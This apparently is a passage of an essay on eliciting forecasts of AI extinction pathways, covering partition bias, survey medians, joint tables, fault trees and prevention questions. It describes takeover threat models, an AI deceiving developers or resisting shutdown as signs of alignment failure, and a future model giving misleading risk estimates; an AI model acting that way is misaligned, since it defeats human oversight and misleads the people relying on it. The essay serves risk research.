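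Fox and Clemen found the pull in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it affected even leading experts in decision analysis, whose job includes asking people for probabilities. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* offers one explanation, in which people estimate a probability by combining examples they bring to mind with an initial assumption that all options are equally likely. Someone who can think of only a few examples relies more on the initial assumption.

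Respondents have no past cases of extinction by AI to recall, so the list of options might strongly influence their answers. It may have less influence on people who work on AI risk, because they have thought about these scenarios for years.

The early experiments were small, and a recent replication found weaker effects. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) tested 603 Americans in a repeat of four studies from 2003. Each person answered questions in one of two wordings. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven. The table gives the median answers.

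| Event | Wording that suggests two possibilities | Wording that suggests more | Equal share under the second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 24% | 15% | 14% |
| Michigan wins a title among seven lacrosse teams | 20% | 15% | 14% |
| IBM rises most of 30 stocks | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs for 100 people | 70% | 50% | 10% |

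All five medians moved in the predicted direction, including the fourth, where the equal share was higher under the second wording. The IBM difference could easily be chance, though. In another study from 2003, people chose between a sure $10 and a bet that paid $50 if General Motors rose most. The wording affected their choices, with 23% taking the bet under one wording and 11% under the other. In the replication, which used IBM because General Motors had left the index, the figures were 21% and 24%. The change of company might matter less than the fact that some of the original participants received real money according to their choices.

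Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, which seems fair. Only the wording differed between their two groups, whereas a survey that lists six pathways suggests much more explicitly how to divide up the possibilities.

### Traders make the same mistake

A market might remove this bias, because a trader who notices that prices depend on the list can profit from correcting them. Sonnemann, Camerer, Fox and colleagues tested this in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013).

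In one study, 192 people traded on the future values of financial, sports and weather events. The possible values fell into four ranges, but each group of traders saw only three options, because one group saw the two lowest ranges combined and another saw the two highest combined. The Journalist's Resource's *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* gives the prices for the temperature in the German city of Münster. In the group that saw the two highest ranges separately, 20 to 23.9°C traded at 35.4% and 24°C or more at 49.6%, for a total of 85.0%. In the group that saw them combined, 20°C or more traded at 70.7%.

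On average, splitting a range in two raised its total price by 27 percentage points for financial events, 23 for sports and 15 for weather. Traders who knew nothing and priced all three options equally would have produced an increase of 33 points, from 33% for the combined range to 67% for the two separate ranges together. In the simple formula, $w$ was about 80% for finance, 69% for sports and 45% for weather.

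That pull is very strong, but the trading lasted only 20 minutes. In a longer experiment, 456 people bet over several weeks on how many games four basketball teams would win and how many goals four World Cup teams would score. Their own probabilities for the separate ranges still added up to more than their probabilities for the combined ranges, by a median of 20 points for basketball and 15 for football.

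Sonnemann and colleagues also looked at markets they hadn't set up. In 153 markets on economic indicators, prices were useful forecasts but were biased towards equal probabilities. They also studied horse races from 1992 to 2001, with 6.3 million starts according to Caltech. Bettors thought outsiders had a better chance when fewer horses were running, as this bias predicts. People may instead bet on outsiders because they enjoy long odds, and each of the other results might have its own explanation, but no single alternative explains all four results.

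If the bias persists even when traders can win real money, there is little reason to expect it to disappear from markets on extinction, where nobody can collect winnings.

### Fifteen stories in which things turn out well

Yudkowsky warns about unpacking in the Manifold description of his market on why AGI might have an okay outcome. He says he can think of at least fifteen stories about how things might turn out well, but the answers are too short to explain why each story is unlikely, so a reader gets fifteen chances to overestimate one. He adds that a longer list need not make a good outcome more likely. One answer, which stood at 3%, is a joke about this problem, in which things turn out well because somebody divided the good outcomes into lots of categories.

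The warning is about the probability of an okay outcome, but this market's prices estimate the probability of each reason for that outcome, assuming it happens. They should therefore add up to about 100% however many answers there are. The list could still mislead someone who reads fifteen ways to survive before estimating how likely survival is.

The same argument applies to lists of extinction scenarios. Someone who reads Zoellner's seven pathways, each with its own story, has seven chances to overestimate a probability, and may give a higher total probability of extinction than someone who only heard "AI could kill everyone". Yudkowsky also mentions the opposite trick, in which breaking an outcome into a long series of necessary steps can make it seem very unlikely. Six steps with a 70% chance each give a total of about 12%. Someone who would have said 30% without the list may not notice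 that some of the 70% figures should have been higher, given that the earlier steps had happened.

In the market itself, the list affects which answers lead. When it had 559 traders, these were the most popular:

- Something simple works, such as training an AI on human data and then training it to be unfailingly nice (17%).
- Ordinary alignment work turns out to be easier than Yudkowsky expects (15%).
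- AI does the alignment research for us (13%).

When Manifold's market had 593 traders, the first of these was at 19% and the second at 9%. The answer describing slow and gradual progress had risen from 8% to 18%, and the answer for "something wonderful" that none of the listed answers describes well had risen from 8% to 16%. The meaning of that last answer depends on the rest of the list, because adding another answer would take cases away from it, and its text includes a warning about this. Another answer, in which early AI makes civilisation saner and better at coordinating, comes with a note that it can overlap with others.

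Manifold also has a version of the question where traders write the answers themselves. Its 349 traders put "We create a truth economy" first at 15%, followed by "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" at 14%. (Krantz is a Manifold user who promotes the truth economy.) The answer that Yudkowsky is trying to solve the wrong problem with the wrong methods came third at 12%. None of these is on Yudkowsky's own list. The two markets have different traders, some of whom were clearly joking, so the list doesn't explain all of the difference. Still, the two markets give very different impressions of why AI might turn out well.

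### What 75 researchers said in 2020

The survey by Clarke and colleagues, from August 2020, is a rare case in which specialists gave probabilities for several pathways at once. It predates ChatGPT by two years, so it is better evidence about how such surveys work than about what researchers think now. The 75 respondents (56% of those asked) gave a probability to each of these scenarios, given an existential catastrophe from AI:

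- Superintelligence: a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world.
- Influence-seeking AI: developers accidentally train many AIs to seek influence, and people die out or permanently lose all influence when those AIs fail catastrophically.
- Easy-to-measure goals: AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
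- War: people fight a war that AI made worse and that would not have been an existential catastrophe without AI.
- Misuse: one or more people deliberately misuse AI.
- Other scenarios.

Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* illustrates the third scenario with a robot policeman that is assigned to reduce the crime rate and makes crimes as hard as possible to report.

The list doesn't correspond to the pathways in the joint table. The first scenario combines foom with alignment failure, so someone who expected a hostile AI to take over slowly would have had to count that outcome elsewhere. The list omits race dynamics, though a race could be part of any of the scenarios. The survey therefore can't show what share of extinctions would involve a foom or a race.

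The descriptions included two limited rules for overlapping cases. "Misuse" excluded certain wartime cases, which gave war priority over it, and "easy-to-measure goals" excluded cases that also fitted either of the first two scenarios. But neither rule covered the case of a terrorist deliberately building a hostile superintelligence, which could count as the first scenario or as misuse.

The results were remarkably flat:

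| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five named scenarios | 10% to 12.5% | 15% to 18% |
| Other scenarios | 20% | 25% |

The researchers rated their confidence in their answers at a median of 2, on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die). Individual respondents divided probability very unevenly among the scenarios. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios.

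The high figure for "other scenarios" is surprising given the fault-tree experiments, in which people gave too little weight to the catch-all category. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up. If researchers, like the mechanics in those experiments, give too little weight to unlisted possibilities, even 20% may be too low.

Part of the figure may also come from the survey's odd definition, which counted any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 in a world without AGI, if an aligned AGI would have prevented it. The researchers had meant to include such cases but conceded that the instructions didn't make this clear. They said the results should serve only as "signposts" because of limitations like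 this one and the overlaps between scenarios.

### Why the medians don't add up to 100%

The six medians add up to somewhere between 70% and 82.5%. The first three scenarios all involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them 50% together, but their separate medians add up to at most 37.5%. Neither result is a mistake, because the sum of several medians can differ from the median of the sums.

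A median is the middle answer for one question, and the person in the middle for one scenario needn't be in the middle for another. Suppose three researchers gave these answers:

| | Super-intelligence | Influence-seeking AI | Easy-to-measure goals | Everything else | First three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 40% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Researcher 2 | 5% | 40% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
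| Researcher 3 | 5% | 5% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| **Median** | **5%** | **5%** | **5%** | **50%** | **50%** |
| **Mean** | **17%** | **17%** | **17%** | **50%** | **50%** |

Each researcher's answers add up to 100%, but the medians of the four categories add up to 65%. All three researchers agree that misaligned AI accounts for half of the catastrophes and disagree only about the form it would take. Someone who added up the first three medians would conclude that the researchers gave misaligned AI 15%.

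Means don't have this problem if everyone answers every question, and the means in the table add up to 100% apart from rounding. In the real survey, they add up to somewhere between 100% and 115%. One reason the total could exceed 100% is that people skipped scenarios they had thought about for less than an hour, so each mean may come from a slightly different group.

Quoting the medians alone would therefore understate the concern about misaligned AI. But the three scenarios were three of the six options, so a respondent who knew nothing and divided the probability equally would also have given them a total of 50%.

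### Real disagreement or equal shares?

Astral Codex Ten reported that no scenario clearly won the survey, and found this surprising because war and misuse seem much more practical than a sudden superintelligence. The researchers may have disagreed in ways that cancelled out, or they may not have known what to think and drifted towards equal shares for the six options listed.

The simplest form of the second reading is wrong, because if everyone had divided the probability equally among the six options, every answer would have been about 17%, with no spread. The average distance from the mean would be zero if everyone agreed, and about 28 percentage points if the respondents formed six equal groups that each gave 100% to a different option. The actual figures ranged from 9 to 18 points, so the disagreement was large, though far from total.

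A partial drift is harder to rule out, and the low confidence is a reason to suspect one. But the survey data limit how large it could be. With six options, the formula above makes every answer at least $w/6$, because even a scenario that someone considers impossible gets an equal share of $w$. Since 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario, $w$ can't have been more than 30% for them.

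A 30% pull toward an even split isn't strong enough to explain the flat results. The means for the five named scenarios were within 3 percentage points of each other. If every answer had been pulled that far, the means of respondents' underlying beliefs would still have been within about 4.3 points of each other (3 divided by 0.7).

This calculation depends on a crude formula. A researcher might confidently give one scenario 2% and still drift toward equal shares on the other five. The 30% limit also doesn't apply to the remaining 23% of respondents, so some of them may have drifted much more. Still, disagreement seems to explain more of the pattern than equal shares do.

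The drift could matter more for comparisons between broad groups of scenarios. Suppose a researcher with a pull of 30% gave misaligned AI a total of 50% when it had three of the six options. If the survey had merged those three into one, leaving four options, the researcher would have given misaligned AI 42.5%. A survey with one option for misaligned AI and three for kinds of misuse would probably have made researchers look more worried about misuse than about misaligned AI.

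The list may also have affected how researchers described changes in their own views. About 69% said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the roughly four years before the survey. New arguments are a good reason to move probability from an old scenario to new ones, but a longer list would have lowered the old scenario's share even if nobody had found those arguments very convincing.

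Some of the disagreement may have been about how to classify scenarios rather than about AI. Suppose two researchers agree that 30% of catastrophes involve a terrorist deliberately building a hostile superintelligence, another 10% involve only a hostile superintelligence, and another 10% involve only misuse. One counts the terrorist scenario under superintelligence and answers 40% for superintelligence and 10% for misuse. The other counts it under misuse and answers 10% and 40%. They differ only in how they classify that scenario, though their answers make them seem to disagree about the risks.

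People also tended to worry slightly more about scenarios close to their own work. According to Astral Codex Ten, people in policy gave somewhat higher probabilities to war and misuse, while technical researchers gave somewhat higher probabilities to AI that pursues the wrong goals. The differences were on the order of 15% versus 10%. Perhaps people choose a field because they think its problems are the most serious, or examples from their own work come to mind more easily. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

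### Asking about AI alone

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids a list by asking about one cause at a time. Its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) asks whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to "an artificial intelligence failure-mode". Separate questions cover other causes, including nuclear war and biotechnology. The AI question opened in October 2018 and closes in 2100. The forecast from 384 forecasters stood at 30%, with a range from 10% to 66.6%.

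The 30% is AI's share among all causes of a global catastrophe, which doesn't have to be an extinction, so it is not a pathway's share in the sense used for the joint table. It is also unclear whether "failure-mode" includes a pandemic that a terrorist designed with an obedient AI, so the answers to the AI and biotechnology questions could overlap.

Asking about each cause separately doesn't remove the pull towards equal shares either, because a yes-or-no question has two options and so draws people towards 50%. Suppose a forecaster believes that AI would be to blame for 20% of global catastrophes, but gives answers that are 30% of the way from that belief to an equal share. The forecaster would answer 29% to a yes-or-no question and 19% when given a list of six causes. If separate questions about several causes all raise answers like this, the probabilities can easily add up to more than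 100% even if the causes don't overlap.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 replied, most of them academics in machine learning. They rated how strongly they agreed with each of nine statements, so they didn't have to divide probability among scenarios.

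| Statement | Agree |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a tool tended to believe that we could turn it off and that others overstate the risks. People who saw it as an agent expected it to develop drives of its own. Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety concepts.

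These clusters suggest why experts might disagree about pathways. Someone who thinks AI will remain a tool should presumably give alignment failure a small share of extinction risk and misuse a larger one, even if they consider extinction very unlikely. But the agreement figures can't be converted into shares of risk. Although 51% expect AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, this doesn't mean the drive would be present in 51% of extinctions. A person could expect AI to develop that drive and still think a terrorist would cause extinction first.

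## Ways of asking that need no main pathway

A survey that lists scenarios makes each forecaster decide where the overlapping cases go. Forecasters can avoid that decision if the survey asks about each feature of an extinction separately, and then how often those features occur together. The answers fill in a joint table, from which anyone can later calculate a ranking or an equal split.

### A procedure for forecasters

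The survey should first fix the event and the date. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked whether the world's population would fall below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause. They took this question from the 2022 extinction tournament, where AI counted as a proximate cause if the event would have been extremely unlikely without AI's substantial involvement in the year before. Other definitions would work if everyone uses the same one.

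The survey writer then chooses three or four features and gives each one a test that an observer with complete records could apply. It helps to learn first what forecasters mean by the terms. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* describes an exercise in which people sort cards with AI safety terms into groups and explain their reasons. Many cards fit several groups, so people may copy them. If they keep copying the card for race dynamics, the survey writer shouldn't offer race dynamics as an alternative to the other answers.

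Here are possible wordings for the three pathways in the joint table. "The system" means any AI that helped cause the deaths, or any earlier AI that helped build that AI.

- Foom: Did AI go from matching the best human programmers to outperforming the best human experts at nearly all mental work in less than twelve months, with AI doing most of the research?
- Alignment failure: Did the system pursue a goal that its human developers had not intended and would have rejected, as shown by behaviour such as deceiving them or resisting shutdown? (Answer no if it was only obeying someone's harmful order, even if its developers had trained it to refuse.)
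- Race dynamics: Did a company or government skip safety tests, reduce human oversight or overrule its own safety staff when developing or using the system, and did its managers give a competitor's progress as a reason in writing?

The race ending of *AI 2027* gets three yeses, because the jump in ability takes nine months and OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 against the wishes of its safety researchers. Gradual disempowerment gets two noes, then probably a yes. A cult that uses an obedient AI to kill everyone gets three noes if nobody rushed to build the AI.

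Tests like these will sometimes give the wrong answer. The one for race dynamics misses companies whose managers keep their reasons out of writing, and it wrongly includes companies that would have skipped testing anyway and used a rival as an excuse. McCaslin and colleagues' question writers drafted several versions of each question and looked for cases where each would give a wrong yes or a wrong no. That can't remove every error, but it helps forecasters see what they are estimating.

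Forecasters can assign probabilities to the eight combinations by answering seven conditional questions, such as "Of 100 extinctions that involved a race, how many would also involve an alignment failure?"

With the numbers in the illustrative joint table, the published result could read: "If AI causes extinction before 2100, we expect alignment failure to be present in 70% of cases, race dynamics in 68%, foom in 41% and none of these in 13%. The most common combinations are all three (30%) and alignment failure with a race but no foom (22%)." The total probability of extinction should appear next to these figures. If several people answer, the survey's organizers should average their tables row by row rather than take medians, which may not add up to 100%.

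### Checking the answers against each other

The eight numbers add up to 100% automatically if they come from conditional questions, because each answer only divides a group of cases in two. Forecasters should still check the finished table, because it may give foom a share they find absurd. People who enter the eight numbers directly have to check the total as well.

Another check compares the conditional answers with the total risk. Someone might put the probability of extinction at 1%, the probability of some warning sign at 20%, and the probability of extinction if that sign occurs at 10%. The probability of both happening would then be 2%, which is more than the 1% they gave for extinction overall. In McCaslin and colleagues' survey, people were asked to revise answers that contradicted each other in this way.

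Manifold's *Will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* shows what can happen without such a check. It uses several questions from that study, and three of them come with a price for each answer:

| Event | Extinction risk if it happens | Extinction risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Developers shut down an AI for seeking power, before 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| AI cuts many people off from money, voting, travel or similar, before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
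| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years, 2023–2030 | 13% | 5% |

The overall risk must lie between the two numbers in every row. It is at least 13% by the first row and at most 13% by the last, so it must be 13%. But a trader who accepts all these prices must be certain that developers won't shut down a power-seeking AI and that revenue will keep doubling. The market had only two traders, so its prices are poor evidence about extinction. The problem would be just as hard to notice in a larger market that showed the prices one at a time.

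### Turning stories into features

It is also possible to extract features from a question that has already asked people to choose one story. A commenter on LessWrong tried this with Yudkowsky's market on why AGI might have an okay outcome. The commenter made a grid with a row for each story and a column for each feature, using some tags of their own and some from another reader, and added up the prices of the stories under each tag. Leaving out the answer "other", which stood at about 22%, the totals included:

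| Feature of the story | Total |
|---|---|
| Things go well mostly through luck | 74% |
| No special effort, such as a huge push or global coordination | 63.5% |
| Nothing slows AI development down | 54.5% |
| Alignment turns out to be easy | 49.3% |

This wasn't obvious from the original list, which spread the probability over many stories. Four stories that combined luck, no slowdown and no special effort added up to 27%, though the highest was only 9%. The commenter thought this combination was the traders' default view of how things go well, and that people who disagreed should argue against it directly.

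The totals are less precise than they look. Another 46.7% went to stories that didn't mention how hard alignment was, and traders who bought those may have had any view about it. That leaves only about 4% for stories in which alignment was hard. The prices also reflect only which story the judge will choose. If global coordination and easy alignment both helped, but the judge chose a story about easy alignment, the coordination would not appear in the totals.

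Tags also depend on who applies them. The commenter counted every story with easy alignment as lucky, along with some others, and worried that rewriting the stories had changed their meaning. Asking traders about luck and coordination separately would have avoided most of these problems.

### What would happen if the race stopped

Someone choosing a policy needs to know how much it would reduce the risk, and a pathway's share doesn't show that. They can ask about the policy's effect directly with a prevention question, such as "Suppose a treaty stops all racing between AI developers from 2028. What is the probability that AI causes extinction before 2100?"

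This is different from asking how likely extinction is *given that* there is no race. Suppose that AI progress is fast in half of all futures and slow in the other half, and that fast progress makes companies and governments much more likely to race. With invented numbers, 1,000 futures might divide like this:

| Progress | Race? | Futures | Extinctions | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Yes | 400 | 80 | 20% |
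| Fast | No | 100 | 14 | 14% |
| Slow | Yes | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Slow | No | 400 | 4 | 1% |

The total risk is 10%. In the 500 futures without a race there are 18 extinctions, so the risk given no race is 3.6%. Most of these futures are safe mainly because progress is slow, and a treaty wouldn't slow it, so we can't conclude that a treaty could reduce the risk to 3.6%.

If a treaty stopped every race and changed nothing else, the risk would be 14% in all 500 futures with fast progress and 1% in all 500 with slow progress. In the notation of Judea Pearl, who writes "do" for a deliberate intervention, the two calculations are

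$$P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{no race}) = 0.2 \times 14\% + 0.8 \times 1\% = 3.6\%$$

$$P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{do(no race)}) = 0.5 \times 14\% + 0.5 \times 1\% = 7.5\%$$

The treaty therefore prevents 25 of the 100 extinctions, even though a race was present in 82. A funder who relied on the 82% share would overestimate the treaty's value more than threefold.

The same problem arises in real forecasts. One of McCaslin and colleagues' questions was whether there would be no aligned AGI by 2070. Superforecasters thought that extinction was less likely if there were none, at 0.8 times their usual estimate on average. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters thought a world without aligned AGI was more likely to have no AGI at all than to have only misaligned AGI. That reasoning is sensible, but the study did not require its questions to be about causes, and the result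 does not imply that making alignment fail would make people safer.

A prevention question should therefore include an instruction not to treat the treaty as evidence about anything else. "Assume the world before 2028 is exactly as you now expect" is a good start. The question also has to describe the treaty, because one that bans large training runs would slow progress as well as stop the race, and might prevent many more deaths than one that only stops the race.

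Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in leading AI development, held a two-day workshop to compare policies. They built four scenarios for 2030 from two main uncertainties. The first was how fast AI would take off and whether it would leave one leading power or several. The second was whether labs and countries would cooperate or compete. Teams of AI experts and forecasters then worked on questions about particular policies and developments. The results were tentative because there were only about 20 participants, and each question received five or six forecasts on average. But the organizers could ask about policies without deciding whether speed or competition was the main danger.

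A disadvantage of prevention questions is that nobody will ever observe both the world with the treaty and the world without it. A survey could still reward forecasters through reciprocal scoring, despite its weaknesses.

### A fault tree with six necessary conditions

Engineers have long used fault trees to study accidents in systems such as nuclear power plants. The accident is at the top of the tree, and the events that could lead to it branch below. An AND gate means all the events beneath it must happen, and an OR gate means one is enough.

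Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI that improves itself until it can take over the world. Their catastrophe requires all six of these conditions:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- People build an AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- People's attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
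- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from causing harm.

Lower in the tree, OR gates show different ways to meet a condition. For example, the first self-improving AI could have a new design or be a digital copy of a human brain. Copying a brain has an AND gate beneath it because it requires scanning the brain, translating the scan into digital form and running a simulation. Barrett and Baum also added boxes for decisions that could change the probabilities, such as setting up review boards for risky research.

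This model can't have a main pathway. Every catastrophe in it requires both failed containment and unsafe goals, so each factor accounts for 100% of them, and preventing either would prevent them all. The tree doesn't represent race dynamics separately, although Barrett and Baum mention a race as a reason to launch an AI early.

The choice of gate can matter more than the probabilities. Suppose developers take one set of safety measures before an AI starts improving itself and another set during the process, and each set independently fails 30% of the time. If either set is enough for safety, disaster requires both to fail, which has a probability of 9%. If both sets are needed, either failure causes disaster, and the probability is 51%. Barrett and Baum didn't know which was right, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". A forecaster who thought the two were equally likely would put the probability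 of disaster at 30%.

AND and OR gates in a fault tree are easy to confuse. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if the measures for containing a superintelligence fail. In the next sentence they restate this as a different model, in which the AI becomes superintelligent *and* nothing contains it. They assigned no probabilities to the tree, so the confusion affects no published estimate.

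### Four failure modes built from shared conditions

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a much larger attempt, which turned a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements about AI risk into a software model that can take probability estimates. Separate parts of the model cover topics such as how people might build highly capable AI, how fast it might then improve, and whether safety research succeeds. These parts feed into several scenarios in which humanity passes a point of no return.

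*Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* explains that last step. The table lists some of the conditions for each outcome. A decisive advantage means enough power to overcome any opposition.

| Outcome | Someone gains a decisive advantage | AI is misaligned | Society depends on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Yes | Yes, unless the people in charge have terrible goals | Not required |
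| Slow catastrophe, as AIs pursue poor substitutes for what people want | No | Yes | Probably |
| Many AIs together take power from people | No | Yes | Probably |
| Competition destroys most of what people value | No | Not required | Not required |

A forecaster estimates the probability of misaligned AI once, and the model uses it for several outcomes. Rapid improvement (foom) leaves less time to correct an AI's behaviour and also makes it easier for one project to pull ahead of the rest. The model therefore doesn't divide a single probability between foom and alignment failure.

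The model's final outcomes do compete, since the last three can happen only if nobody gains a decisive advantage. If people slowly lost control to many AI systems and one of those systems then took over, the model would count that as a takeover, much as a priority rule would. *Modeling Failure Modes* acknowledges that the outcomes shouldn't be as separate as the model makes them.

MTAIR made more progress on the structure of its model than on the numbers. When *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* appeared, the team had tested its card-sorting exercise internally but not yet on outside experts. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* describes a successor, AMTAIR, that aims to automate turning written arguments into formal models, and notes that Carlsmith spent months building his by hand.

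### Seventy-five questions about the years before extinction

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, mostly for about an hour each. Participants gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then described events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate. The interviewers usually asked about three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. A team that included the interviewers then turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions.

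Eight superforecasters gave quick answers to all 75, which helped to select 13 for a longer survey. To rank the questions, the study measured how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction each answer would be expected to remove:

$$\text{uncertainty removed} = \frac{H(U) - \big[P(c)\,H(U \mid c) + P(\text{not } c)\,H(U \mid \text{not } c)\big]}{H(U)}$$

Here $U$ is extinction, $c$ is the event in the question and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero at 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. A question scores well if its answer would change the forecast a lot and both answers are reasonably likely.

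The most informative question for superforecasters was whether AI would accidentally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the world would respond ineffectively. It reduced their uncertainty by only 6.3% on average, and one person's strong opinion raised that figure. Among the questions for 2030, those from the interviews were still about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites.

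A question about an AI arms race had almost no effect on estimates of extinction. It defined an arms race as either a close contest between the United States and China or very high private investment with no dominant company. Superforecasters gave this a 39% chance, and on average it left their estimate of extinction unchanged. The experts' estimate rose by a factor of 1.1. A pathway's share of extinctions is its probability multiplied by the factor by which it changes the estimate, so the superforecasters' answers imply that an arms race would be present in roughly 39% of extinctions and would be just as common in futures where people survive. This is another reason not to read a large share as evidence that a pathway is dangerous.

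Seven superforecasters also assessed all 16 combinations of answers to four yes-or-no questions. They estimated the probability of each combination, then the risk of extinction if it happened. The probabilities had to add up to 100%, and each forecaster saw the total risk their answers implied. On average, that risk was 0.94%. It was about 0.3 times as high if none of the four events happened and 10.7 times as high if all of them did.

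The combinations matter because an unlikely one can account for a disproportionate share of the extinction risk. Two of the four events were the accidental deaths with an ineffective response, and a judgement by experts that pathogens able to cause extinction would soon be feasible and fairly cheap. The superforecasters gave a 2.82% probability that both would happen, and a 6.21% risk of extinction if they did. Multiplying these and dividing by 0.94% shows that this combination accounted for about 19% of the extinction risk.

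This method may be easier than starting from an extinction, because forecasters can think about events in the order they would happen. But it did not bring people with different views much closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a related study of people who were either worried or sceptical about AI. It reports that one of the best short-term questions would be expected to close only about one percentage point of a 20-point gap.

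By September 2026, researchers still had no standard way to build such models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two leading proposals. One breaks selected scenarios into steps and estimates how much AI helps with each. The other links the relevant conditions in a network of conditional probabilities. Researchers have applied both mainly to cyberattacks, which, unlike human extinction, have some history to learn from.

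### What these methods cost

Each added feature doubles the number of combinations. Three features need seven conditional answers, four need 15 and five need 31. McCaslin and colleagues told superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each question in the main survey. At that pace, the questions for three features would take more than two hours, those for four would take five hours and those for five would take over ten. They gave the survey with 16 combinations only to superforecasters because it was so much work.

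Language models could answer in place of some experts at lower cost. Jackson and colleagues call some early results promising but warn that asking AI systems to estimate the danger from AI is circular. A future model might also have reasons to give misleading answers.

More detail doesn't always improve an estimate. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that a complex model with little data would look accurate without being so. Krys, one of Jackson's co-authors, prefers detailed models to a single broad question, based on his experience of asking experts for estimates. Both positions seem reasonable for cyberattacks. For extinction, where there is no data on past cases, three or four features are probably as many as anyone can judge carefully.

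Small probabilities are especially hard to judge. If the total risk is 1% and a combination makes up 2% of extinctions, its probability is 0.02%, which few people can tell from 0.05%. Even experienced forecasters' totals can change a lot between surveys. One superforecaster went from 0.1% in the main survey to 0.4% in the one with 16 combinations, and another went from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues thought that recent events or the exercise itself might explain this. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking about shares separately from the total and by merging the rarest combinations in the published results.

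Yes-or-no questions also pull people towards 50%, so asking about features doesn't remove every bias that comes from the list of options.

A joint table can be summarized in a short headline for journalists and officials, who would rather read that one pathway is the biggest danger than study eight rows. One example is "Forecasters expect most AI extinctions to involve both a race and an alignment failure", which is true of 52% of cases in the illustrative table. Prevention questions provide an even more useful headline if forecasters rank the policies in the same order. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give different estimates of a risk but the same answer about which measure would reduce it most.

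### When one answer is enough

A single-answer question is fine when the options can't overlap, as with the decade in which extinction happens. It is also reasonable when overlaps are rare, which a survey writer can check by first asking a few people to fill in a joint table. Pathways such as foom and alignment failure will probably overlap too often to pass this check.

A market that has to pay out on exactly one answer can use a priority rule written into its labels. A funder with enough money for only one project can ask which of five projects would lower the probability of extinction most. That question has one answer unless two projects tie, and forecasters can reach it without deciding which pathway is the main one.
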